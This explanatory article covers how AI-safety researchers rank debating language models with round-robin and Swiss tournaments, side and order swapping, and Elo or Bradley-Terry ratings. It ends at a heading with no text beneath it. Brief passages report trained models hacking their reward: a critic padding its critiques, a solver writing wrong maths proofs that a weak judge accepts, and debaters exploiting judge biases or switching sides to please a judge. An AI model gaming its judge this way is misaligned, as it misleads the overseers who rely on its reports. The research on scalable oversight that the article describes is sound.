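# Ranking Debating Language Models with Round-Robin Tournaments and Elo Ratings

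## Debates between language models and why the debaters are ranked

In a debate between language models, two models argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or a third model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. The judge normally knows less than the debaters, or is less capable, and so has to rely on what they write. AI safety researchers study these debates because people will need some way to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers also need to know how good each model is at debating. Several groups have measured this the way chess players are rated, with a tournament and Elo ratings. Elo gives each player one number, set so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other.

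### How a debate runs

A researcher takes a question with two candidate answers, normally one correct and one wrong, and assigns each debater one answer to defend, called its side. Debaters usually don't pick their sides, so a model defends the wrong answer in about half its debates.

Debates consist of a few short speeches. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave each debater two. Both models wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then a follow-up after seeing both openings. The judge read all four speeches as a single transcript and named a winner, with a confidence between 50% and 100%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds, capped each argument at 150 words, and gave every debater a scratchpad that neither the opponent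 nor the judge could see.

Both of these formats are simultaneous, so neither debater sees what the other is writing within a round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying and also gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that this gave the second speaker an unfair advantage in debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debates in how often the judge chose the right answer. The two findings may not conflict, because a bias toward the second speaker can largely cancel out of the judge's accuracy when the correct answer comes second about half the time.

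The judge tries to find the correct answer, but a debater wins whenever the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is correct. Being good at debating therefore means being good at convincing this particular judge, which can include exploiting its weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are worse, so they imposed word limits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in training. With no word limit, a critic trained to convince a judge began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem.

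Some papers use "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models exchange answers and then vote, with no judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish this from judged debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. These discussions have no winner or loser, so they provide no results for ranking the models.

### Why researchers want a ranking

Companies train language models partly by having people, or other models, grade their answers. This works as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for cases where the grader can't. Two equally capable models argue against each other, and each can win by pointing out errors the grader would have missed. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

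Some of the evidence so far is encouraging. In the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for maths solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted as correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic (now under a word limit) arguing against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and the share who picked the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse.

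A supervisor would most like to know whether judges become more accurate as models get better at debating, or just easier to fool. To study that, a researcher needs debaters of differing skill and a way to tell which are more skilled without using an answer key. Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, so a measure of skill that needed one would fail where people wanted to use it. And if "skilled" meant "leads the judge to correct answers", the finding that skilled debaters lead judges to correct answers would be true by definition.

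Khan and colleagues used the judge's approval as their only measure of persuasiveness. This measure requires just a record of which side the judge picked.

### The hidden story

Studying how to supervise a better-informed system requires a judge who knows less than the system does. The early studies arranged this by hiding a story from the judge. They took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages that the debaters chose to quote.

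A debater could invent a quotation, so in Khan and colleagues' version, software compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified only if it matches. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more freely.

Quotations don't settle every debate, though. Arnesen and colleagues include a debate about why a family in one story is travelling. One debater argues that the family are missionaries, quoting a relative on building up a community. The other argues that they are after money, quoting the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. The judge can't read the text around either quotation.

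Judges did far better with debates than without them. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, which is guessing. After a debate they were right 76% of the time, and with the story itself in front of them about 92%. Human judges went from 60% to 88%. (The models were those of 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are history by now. The set-up is what lasted.)

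It is less clear how much of this carries over to other kinds of question. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that superhuman AI will probably surpass people in reasoning and many other abilities, not only in what it has read. They tested debate on nine tasks. On the three that hid a text from the judge, debate beat the judge's unaided guess for every judge but the weakest. On the six that hid nothing, it brought a small gain or none. Elasky and colleagues take the weaker results with visible texts as a sign that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. In their own experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge could see everything, adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

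Hiding the story from the judge also matters for the rankings. Kenton and colleagues found that ratings spread out more on the hidden-text tasks than on the text-only tasks where the judge saw everything. They suggest that a judge who can't look anything up depends more on what the debaters say, so differences in skill show up more. This gives researchers a reason to hide text from the judge when they want to separate debaters by skill.

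### Win rate and judge accuracy

These experiments produce two measures that are easy to confuse. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks its side against another model. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer, and researchers usually measure it in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself.

A debater's win rate can differ widely from the judge's accuracy. Suppose models X and Y debate each question twice, swapping answers, and X always wins. X's win rate is 100%, but the judge is right only half the time, because the judge picks whichever answer X defends. If X instead debates a copy of itself, its win rate is 50% whatever the judge decides, because one copy wins each debate and the other loses. Since both sides are then equally skilled, only the winning answer can vary, and judge accuracy measures how often that answer is right.

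Debaters can be rated even on questions with no known answer, where judge accuracy cannot be computed. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2025 study, running a full tournament in which four models argued over subjective questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win, so the win rate measures whether the training worked, and judge accuracy measures whether the trained debaters help find the truth. Khan and colleagues even drew the questions for the two measurements from separate sets. Experiments are needed to determine whether win rate and judge accuracy rise together, and the results differ by task.

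### The procedure in outline

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, built from four language models with various ways of selecting or revising their arguments. Kenton and colleagues followed their example in July 2024 with five debaters and the wider set of tasks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings to evolve better debating instructions, discarding the lower-rated half in each generation. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) presents a public benchmark that ranks eleven models by their wins in 5,500 debates.

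Debates are attractive as a benchmark because memorised answers don't help much. When Cao and Zhao trained a small model on the test questions, its ordinary test score rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates.

Arnesen and colleagues described their version in September 2024, and it is compact enough to follow from start to finish:

1. Every model in the pool debates every other. Their pool consisted of checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model (a small one, Llama 3 8B) at different stages of training. The least trained had only learned to imitate existing debate transcripts. The most trained had gone on to practise against itself, with the judge's confidence as its reward.
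2. Each pair debates each question twice and swaps sides in between, because some answers are easier to defend than others.
3. The researchers average the judge's confidence in a debater over the two debates, and the debater wins if the average is above 50%. As an illustration, 80% on one side and 35% on the other makes 57.5%, a win. This step needs a judge whose confidence means something. GPT-4-Turbo, their starting point, gave overconfident percentages when asked for them, so they trained it further on human verdicts and read its confidence off the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name.
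4. From the results of all the pairings they fit an Elo score for each model.
5. They convert each score into the chance that the model would beat an average debater, and report that percentage as the model's win rate.

Against the average debater, the checkpoint trained only to imitate transcripts has an estimated win rate of 31%, and the fully trained one 67%. The average debater is not an actual model but represents the whole pool, so including stronger checkpoints would have lowered both estimates. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of the time against the imitation-only model it was trained from.

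## Who debates whom: round-robin and Swiss schedules

The simplest tournament is a round-robin, in which every model debates every other. Its big advantage is that all debaters face the same opponents. But the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters, so researchers usually have to choose which debates to run unless the pool is small.

### Counting the debates

Each of n debaters has n − 1 possible opponents, but n(n − 1) counts every pairing twice, so a round-robin has n(n − 1)/2 pairings. Each pair debates every question twice, swapping sides the second time, so q questions require n(n − 1)q debates.

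Judges can also favour a debater because of its place in the transcript, so researchers often have the judge read each debate twice, swapping the debaters' places the second time. This doubles the number of verdicts without requiring more debates.

With the 291 questions that Khan and colleagues used for their tournament, four debaters would form 6 pairings, which makes 6 × 291 × 2 = 3,492 debates and 6,984 verdicts. Twenty debaters would form 190 pairings, which makes 110,580 debates and 221,160 verdicts, almost 32 times as many for five times as many debaters.

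Some debaters also take far more compute than others. Many of Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote several versions of each argument and submitted the one another model rated most persuasive. The researchers generated three times as many versions as they needed so that enough would fall within the word limits. A debater that picked the best of 32 therefore wrote 96 versions of each argument, or 288 in a three-round debate. In a full round-robin of 20 debaters, it would have written about 3.2 million versions.

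### The Swiss alternative

Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament instead, and called it vital for working quickly and keeping costs down. The format goes back to a Swiss teacher, and e-sports competitions such as those for Dota 2 often use variants of it. According to *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026), its purpose is to rank a large number of players in relatively few rounds without eliminating anyone. Khan and colleagues' version works like this:

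1. The researchers put the debaters in a starting order, from the presumed best to the presumed worst. This is called seeding.
2. Each debater meets the nearest one in the list that it hasn't met yet. If the number of debaters is odd, one sits out the round.
3. The two debate all the questions from both sides. Whoever wins more debates overall gets one point, and the loser gets none.
4. The researchers re-sort the list by points and pair neighbours again, still avoiding rematches.
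5. They stop after log2(n) rounds, rounded up to a whole number. For 20 debaters that is five.
6. They fit Elo ratings to the win rates from all the matches.

The logarithm arises because about half of the unbeaten debaters lose in each round, so 20 become 10, then 5, then 2 or 3, then 1 or 2. If two remain, a fifth round decides between them. Khan and colleagues describe the process as sorting a list, with each round of matches improving the order slightly.

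They stopped after four rounds of ten matches, 40 in total, because the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth round didn't seem worth the money. Each match gave one win rate for each way of assigning the sides, so the ratings are based on 80 win rates. The four rounds took 40 × 291 × 2 = 23,280 debates, about a fifth of what the round-robin would have needed.

How many debates a Swiss tournament saves over a round-robin depends on the size of the pool. The table is illustrative and assumes the full number of rounds, with one debater sitting out each round if the number of debaters is odd.

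| Debaters | Pairings in a round-robin | Swiss rounds | Swiss matches | Matches as a share of pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 11 | 55 | 4 | 20 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 5 | 50 | 26% |
| 35 | 595 | 6 | 102 | 17% |

A Swiss schedule is hardly worth using for four debaters, but for 35 it cuts the number of matches by five-sixths. The number of matches saved grows each time the tournament is repeated. Reedi and colleagues began with 35 sets of debating instructions and held a new Swiss tournament in each of 20 generations. With 35 entrants each time, that is 2,040 matches, compared with 11,900 for round-robins.

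### What the saving costs

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, each debater met 4 of its 19 possible opponents, so 150 of the 190 possible pairings never took place. Most of the missing pairings were between debaters at the top and bottom of the ranking. The rating gap between the best and worst debaters is therefore estimated through a chain of matches involving the debaters in between. This works well if results are consistent along the chain, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the ratings can depend on which of those matches the schedule included.

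It makes sense to skip lopsided matches because when one debater wins nearly every debate, researchers learn which is better but little about how far apart the two are. Matches between near equals also settle the parts of the ranking that are in doubt.

Even in a Swiss schedule, a debater can't have a close match if no other debater is near its strength. *TextCraft* (2026) is a benchmark in which models play a strategy game. Its November 2026 leaderboard used ten Swiss rounds, with 100 games per model. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its games, and the 95% interval around its rating was 372 points wide, compared with 173 points for the fifth-place model, which won 49 games.

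The starting order matters too. Khan and colleagues based theirs on smaller round-robins and assumed that every version of GPT-4-Turbo would beat every version of Claude, which turned out to be wrong. Their list began with seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, followed by seven of Claude 2.1, one of Claude 1.3 and five of GPT-3.5. Applying the pairing rule to that list produces ten first-round matches, eight of them between two versions of the same model. The tournament had only four rounds, so just three remained to correct a mistaken guess about how the model families compare.

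A Swiss ranking is least reliable in the middle. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* notes that tie-breaking rules matter especially there, because Swiss tournaments have so few rounds for the number of players. With 20 debaters and four rounds, roughly seven or eight will finish on two points, however much they differ in skill. Khan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using the points only for pairing and for a provisional ranking. They calculate Elo ratings from win rates, so a debater that wins a match with 80% of the debates gets more credit than one that wins with 51%.

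A Swiss schedule also depends on the judge, whose verdicts determine later pairings. Khan and colleagues reported win rates from three judges for their 40 matches. A new judge can score the existing transcripts of a complete round-robin, since they cover every pairing, but in a Swiss tournament that judge's verdicts might have produced different second-round pairings, for which no transcripts exist.

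### Does the shortcut give the same ranking?

Tournament researchers usually test a format by inventing players of known strength, simulating the tournament many times and checking how well it recovers the true order. With language models, they can also run the full round-robin and compare its ranking with the one the format produces, as two projects outside debate did.

*HumorRank* (2026), which ranks nine models by how funny their writing is, compared a full round-robin of 36 pairings per prompt with Swiss schedules of three rounds (12 pairings) and two rounds (8 pairings). It measured how well the rankings from two different model judges agreed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement averaged 0.889 for the full round-robin, 0.861 for three rounds and 0.806 for two, which means the judges disagreed on average about the order of 2, 2.5 and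 3.5 of the 36 pairs of models. First, eighth and ninth places stayed the same throughout. This is a somewhat indirect test, since two judges could agree on a wrong order, but the three-round schedule seems to have preserved most of the ranking with a third of the comparisons.

*PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave rankings highly consistent with those from the full round-robin and were about twice as efficient.

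Neither result shows that the minimum number of rounds is enough. Three rounds for nine models is one fewer than the formula gives. But *DR-Arena* (2026), a tournament for AI research agents, ran four rounds of Swiss pairing for six agents, where the formula gives three. It started from a random order and added the extra round to reduce the effect of luck in the early matches. Four rounds of three matches cover 12 of the 15 possible pairings, so a full round-robin would have needed only three more matches.

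### Complete schedules

In their 2025 tournament on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues had only four debaters (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and ran the complete round-robin. To achieve what they call "balanced exposure", they had every pair meet and each debater argue both positions. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its stance when the wording changed. Six pairings and two sides make 12 debates per question, or 1,740 in total. In the simultaneous format, the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 3,480 verdicts.

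A complete round-robin doesn't guarantee balanced sides. In the sequential debates, one model chose the position it preferred and the other had to take the opposite one, and then they debated again with the second model choosing. When the two models preferred opposite positions, each argued the same side in both debates.

Cao and Zhao ran the largest complete schedule among these studies in 2025. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and removed the wrong options. One debater defended the official answer. The other was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. After each round from the second onward, the judge could declare a winner or ask for another round, up to five. If there was still no winner, the defender of the official answer won. The judge saw the question and the transcript, but not which answer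 was official.

Eleven models form 55 pairings, and each pair debated 50 questions twice, swapping roles, for a total of 5,500 debates. The transcripts contain just over 11,000 rounds, so most debates must have ended after the minimum of two. Each model debated all ten others on the same questions, for 1,000 debates per model, so Cao and Zhao could rank the models by counting wins. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 and Mistral 7B last with 230. Counting wins would not work in a Swiss tournament, because better debaters face harder opponents and their win totals end up too low.

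GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the eleven debaters, which is a weakness of the design. It came fifth in the debates and third on the ordinary exam, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. In a smaller round-robin on 448 graduate-level science questions, Llama 4 Scout judged five models, including itself, and came first.

A complete round-robin is also awkward to extend. Adding a twelfth model to Cao and Zhao's pool would take 11 new pairings, or 1,100 debates. Cao and Zhao propose a search instead. The new model first debates a model from the middle of the existing ranking, then one from the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on whether it won, and so on. Four matches, or 400 debates, are enough to place it among eleven. The search relies on the ranking having almost no cycles, which they found to be true of their pool. An unlucky result at the start also does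 more harm than in a Swiss tournament, because it sends the model into the wrong half for good.

### Balanced and uneven schedules

A study needs far fewer debates if it doesn't need a precise ranking. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied how confident models are of winning by running 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. The whole study cost $13 in model fees. They fixed the first pairings in advance so that each model argued at least once on each side and met opponents from other companies. They then used Swiss-style matching to group models with similar records, and added a last set of debates to even out the number per model. Each model had 11 to 13 debates, split as equally as possible between proposing and opposing.

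Each model argued six debates on each side, but no two models repeated a motion with the sides exchanged. Prasad and Nguyen's judges picked the opposing side in 71.7% of the debates, so the winner of any one debate may have won because it had the easier side. This advantage largely cancels out in a model's overall record. But the Swiss-style rounds paired models by their records partway through, so a model could meet a stronger opponent partly because it had just been on the favoured side. Khan and colleagues' matches are less affected by this, because both debaters argue both sides of every question before either gets a point.

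A schedule can also include many debates but few per pairing. Cao and Zhao point out that real leagues rarely complete a round-robin, because new models keep joining and some pairings never take place. A hypothetical leaderboard of 35 models has 595 possible pairings. If it ran 1,500 side-swapped pairs of debates, or 3,000 debates in total, it would average only about 2.5 side-swapped pairs per possible pairing. Khan and colleagues ran 291 side-swapped pairs for each of 40 pairings and none for the other 150.

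Models that join such a leaderboard at different times will also differ in which opponents they have faced and how often. A model that has faced mostly weak opponents will have an inflated win rate, so comparing it with the others requires a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

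## Swapping sides and averaging the verdicts

A rating can account for the strength of a model's opponents, but a model can also win a debate for reasons unrelated to skill. It may have the easier answer to defend, the judge may favour its place in the transcript, or it may speak last. Researchers offset these advantages by swapping these conditions between the debaters and combining the verdicts. This stops the advantages from favouring one debater over the other, but the rule for combining the verdicts affects how large the gap between them appears.

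### Three advantages unrelated to skill

An answer may be easier to defend because it is true or because the judge already leans towards it. One of Carro and colleagues' questions asks whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. A model arguing "yes" will probably lose however well it argues. Researchers offset the advantage of the easier side by side-swapping, or holding a second debate with the answers exchanged. They can't do this if the models choose their own sides and choose differently, as sometimes happened in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates.

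A judge may also favour the argument it reads first or the answer labelled A. Order-swapping offsets this by having the judge read the same debate again with the debaters' places exchanged. In Khan and colleagues' version, the answer labelled B becomes A, and its defender's speeches come first in each round.

Swapping the order works only if the speeches don't reveal their original positions. Khan and colleagues kept the letters A and B and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts so that the models wouldn't use them in their arguments. Names like Alice and Bob would also have introduced "his" and "her" into the speeches. Each model saw its own arguments first in the transcript, regardless of the order the judge would later see. In the interactive debates, where a judge can ask questions, human judges often addressed a debater by name or letter, so the researchers couldn't rearrange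 the transcripts and ran those debates twice instead.

Speaking last is an advantage only in sequential debates. Swapping the order of the speeches can't offset it, because the judge would read rebuttals before the arguments they answer. The only remedy is to run a new debate in which the other model opens, which Carro and colleagues call a "pseudo-swap".

Two sequential debates can offset the advantages of defending the easier answer and speaking last, if the models swap both answers and speaking order in the second debate. But researchers then can't measure the two advantages separately. That would take four debates per question for each pair of models, with each model defending each answer once as first speaker and once as second. For Carro and colleagues' 145 questions and six pairings, that would have meant 3,480 sequential debates instead of 1,740.

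### How large the advantages are

The position a model argues can affect the verdict more than which model argues it. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, every model argued both positions on each question, and the judge gave 24 verdicts per question in simultaneous debates and 12 in sequential ones. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same position in the simultaneous debates, and 85.9% did in the sequential debates. Coin flips would have produced averages of about 58% and 61%, because one side usually comes out ahead by luck.

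Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced the verdicts. Some positions may also have had better arguments, especially in moral scenarios with a fairly obvious answer. Which explanation is right makes little difference for ranking debaters, because on most questions the same position usually won whichever model defended it.

Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes reversed their verdict when only the order changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most prone to this, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as human judges. The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% in debates where the order decided the outcome. Its average confidence was lower in those debates, but in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. High stated confidence therefore doesn't show that the arguments decided the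 debate.

They also considered using GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, because its confidence would have been better calibrated, but it always chose A. With such a judge, swapping the order gives every debater a win rate of exactly 50%, which is fair but does not measure skill.

The evidence on speaking last is harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each pairing. An unbiased judge would pick the second speaker about 145 times on average, and would have only about a 2.6% chance of doing so 162 or more times. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most lopsided pairing, in which o3 won 76% of the time. This may be partly because speaking order decides fewer debates when the models differ greatly in skill.

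However, some of this bias may have come from which side each model argued. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, whom the researchers had given a personality that conflicted with the model's own beliefs. Models often switched sides to please this judge, but the actual judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models were less persuasive when arguing against their own beliefs, so the first speaker may have lost partly because it had chosen a side it argued less persuasively. Having each model open once doesn't rule this out, because the model that opened was always the one that chose.

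A study with human judges points the other way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The two sides took turns through an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 41% when the accuser spoke second, so they picked the first speaker's suspect in roughly 61% of debates.

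But there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each was fixed. The two stories in which the correct side opened may have been easier to solve than the two in which the wrong side opened. Liu and colleagues would have needed to run each story in both orders to separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the format. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied discussions in which three models speak in turn and decide on an answer by majority, with no judge. A strong model influenced the result more when it spoke before two weak ones than when it spoke after them. In this format, an early speaker can influence the others before they commit to an answer. Since the better position can't be assumed in advance, it makes sense to swap positions in every format.

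### Three ways to score a pair of debates

Khan and colleagues count verdicts. If debater 1 defends the first answer to every question, its win rate is the share of verdicts in its favour. They then exchange the answers, compute the win rate again and average the two:

average win rate = (win rate defending the first answers + win rate defending the second answers) / 2

The judge reads every transcript in both orders, so each question contributes four verdicts. Debater 1 is more persuasive if its average is above 50%. Khan and colleagues state that this assumes debaters perform equally well across all questions.

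Arnesen and colleagues instead award a win when the judge's mean confidence over the two debates is above 50%, so a mean of 51% counts the same as a mean of 99%.

Arnesen and colleagues also show the debaters to the judge in random order rather than in both orders. Over many questions neither debater gets the better place more often, but each result still depends partly on luck. Suppose the judge gives a debater 98% confidence in one debate because of its place in the transcript, and 10% in the other. The mean is 54%, so the debater wins the question. If it had received 2% in the first debate under the opposite order, the mean would have been 6% and it would have lost. They trained their judge to give less extreme confidences, which should make such cases rarer.

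Carro and colleagues give a debater 1 point for winning both sequential debates on a question, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both. In simultaneous debates they average four verdicts per question, so the score can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Averaged over all questions, these scores equal the share of verdicts won, so this rule agrees with Khan and colleagues'.

### How an uneven position shrinks the gap

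None of these rules favours either debater, as long as the position helps both equally. They can still misstate the difference in skill. The following illustration uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points gives a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

d is the skill gap plus the value of the position on the good side, and the skill gap minus that value on the bad side. If a debater is 100 points better than its opponent and the position is worth 400 points, the debater has an effective lead of 500 points on the good side and wins 94.7% of the time. On the bad side it is effectively 300 points behind and wins 15.1%. Its average win rate is 54.9%, the same as for a debater who is only 34 points better.

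The next table shows the same 100-point skill gap with positions of different value.

| Value of the position | Wins on the good side | Wins on the bad side | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 100 points |
| 100 points | 76.0% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 92 points |
| 200 points | 84.9% | 36.0% | 60.4% | 74 points |
| 400 points | 94.7% | 15.1% | 54.9% | 34 points |
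| 800 points | 99.4% | 1.7% | 50.6% | 4 points |

The gap shrinks because skill has little effect on the verdict when a question is lopsided. Even the better debater usually wins when it argues the stronger side and loses when it argues the weaker one.

Positions of this value aren't far-fetched. If two equal debaters met on a question where one position won 84.5% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, that position would be worth about 295 points. A real gap of 100 points would then appear as about 53. (This treats every question as equally lopsided, which they surely weren't.)

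Large skill gaps shrink by a smaller proportion than small ones, so the measured gaps between successive debaters may not add up to the gap measured directly between the first and last. If position is worth 400 points, a 400-point skill gap appears as 186 points in a direct match, but four 100-point steps appear as 34 points each, or 136 in total. A Swiss tournament, which mostly pairs debaters of similar skill, could therefore make the best and worst debaters look closer together than a round-robin would.

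### How the scoring rule changes the gap

The mean-confidence rule can instead widen the rating gap. If a noise-free judge's confidence always equals the better debater's true chance of winning, say 94.7% in one debate and 15.1% in the other, the mean is 54.9% on every question. The better debater then wins every question, and no finite rating gap corresponds to a 100% win rate.

Real judges are less consistent, and under this rule the size of the gap depends on how much their confidence varies. The lower rows of the next table assume that the mean confidence follows a bell curve centered on 54.9%. In every row, the same two debaters are 100 points apart and the position is worth 400 points.

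| Scoring rule | Better debater's win rate | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts, or 1, 0.5 and 0 | 54.9% | 34 points |
| Count only questions where one debater won both debates | 76.0% | 200 points |
| Mean confidence above 50%, noise-free judge | 100% | No finite value |
| Mean confidence, standard deviation of 5 percentage points | 83.6% | 283 points |
| Mean confidence, standard deviation of 10 points | 68.7% | 137 points |
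| Mean confidence, standard deviation of 20 points | 59.7% | 68 points |

So a steadier judge can spread out the ratings under Arnesen and colleagues' rule even if the debaters are no more different. The 82.5% they report for the fully trained debater against the imitation-only model is a share of side-swapped pairs, so it isn't the trained debater's chance of winning a single debate or directly comparable with a win rate from Khan and colleagues' tournament.

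The 200-point row comes from discarding splits, the questions on which each debater won once. In the illustration, 81% of questions are splits. The better debater wins both debates on 14.3% of questions and loses both on 4.5%. Among these decisive questions, the log-odds of winning are the sum of the log-odds in the two debates, which in rating points is (100 + 400) + (100 − 400) = 200. The value of the position cancels and the skill gap is counted twice, so halving the result gives the correct 100 points, provided that the position is equally valuable to both debaters and neither verdict affects the other.

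Carro and colleagues discarded ties when they tested whether each pairing differed from 50–50. This is a sensible way to find out which debater is better, because ties favour neither. They report 185 decisive trials for the simultaneous debates, about a fifth of the 870 side-swapped pairs if that figure covers all six pairings. For the Elo ratings, they kept the ties and counted each as half a win. Leaving ties out of the win rate would make the debaters look much further apart.

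### Estimating the advantage instead

Sports statisticians have long faced the same problem with home advantage, and they usually estimate it along with the teams' strengths. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a version that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. The ordinary model gives team i, with strength πi, a chance of πi / (πi + πj) against team j. When team i plays at home, the model multiplies its strength by γ, which is the same for every team:

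chance that i wins at home = γπi / (γπi + πj)

The fitting procedure sets the strengths so that each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and sets γ so that the expected number of home wins equals the actual number.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the same idea in log-odds and applies it to chess, where White moves first:

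log-odds that i wins = θi − θj + α/2 if i plays White, or θi − θj − α/2 if i plays Black

Here θ is a player's strength and α is the difference between playing White and playing Black. Glickman fitted an extended model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. White wins 54.5% of the games that aren't drawn between two equal players of average strength, an advantage worth about 32 Elo points.

In the illustration, this method recovers both the skill gap and the position's value exactly. A win rate of 94.7% corresponds to a lead of 500 points, and 15.1% to a deficit of 300. Half the sum of 500 and −300 is the skill gap of 100 points, and half the difference is the position's value of 400. The only change is that researchers convert the two win rates into rating points before averaging them instead of afterwards.

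The method is also useful when the debaters can't swap places. With enough debates among connected opponents, a model that spoke second more often than its rivals can still get a fair rating. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat home advantage as a special case of a broader model, in which any recorded circumstance can shift the log-odds. They note that researchers can use such extensions to rank language models from people's preferences. A debate tournament could include speaking order and place in the transcript in the same way.

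The advantage of arguing for the easier answer is harder to include as a parameter. White moves first in every game of chess, and the second speaker has the last word in every sequential debate, but the first answer may be the easier one on one question and the harder one on the next. A single parameter for "first answer" would combine large advantages in opposite directions and might come out near zero. Each question needs its own parameter, so Khan and colleagues' tournament would have needed 291 of them. That seems feasible, because its 40 matches included 80 debates on each question.

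It works badly with only two debates per question. If the same answer wins both, the best-fitting advantage for that answer is infinite. Butler and Whelan show how to find such cases in sports results and remove those games before estimating the other strengths. Here that would remove every split question and leave only those on which one debater won twice. An ordinary fit to those questions estimates the illustrative 100-point skill gap as 200 points, just as discarding the splits did. The error shrinks with more debates per question.

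### When the advantage is not equal

Both swapping and a shared parameter assume that the advantage is worth the same to both debaters. This isn't quite true even in chess. Glickman let the value of the white pieces vary with the players' strength and found that it was slightly higher for stronger players. White won 55.4% of decisive games between two strong players, compared with 54.5% between two average ones.

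One model may make much better use of the last word than another. Suppose two debaters are otherwise equal, but speaking last is worth 100 Elo points to one and 200 to the other. The first wins 64.0% of the debates in which it speaks last and 24.0% of those in which it speaks first. Its average is 44.0%, so it appears 42 points weaker, even though each model spoke first equally often. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the ranking. Using the last word well is a skill in sequential debates, but it is a poor guide to how the models would compare in simultaneous ones.

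Carro and colleagues' results may contain an example. In their sequential debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash was rated 6 points above GPT-4o (−53.8 against −59.8). In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4o was 53 points ahead (−35.3 against −88.3). Gemini may have gained more than GPT-4o from seeing its opponent's latest argument in the sequential debates. But the models didn't always swap sides in those debates, so an uneven split of the easier positions could also have contributed.

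Models can also be better at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, or the reverse, so some researchers give each model a separate rating for each side. Swapping sides gives both debaters the same number of easy positions, but a single average can't show whether a debater won mainly when defending correct answers or incorrect ones.

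## Turning win rates into Elo ratings

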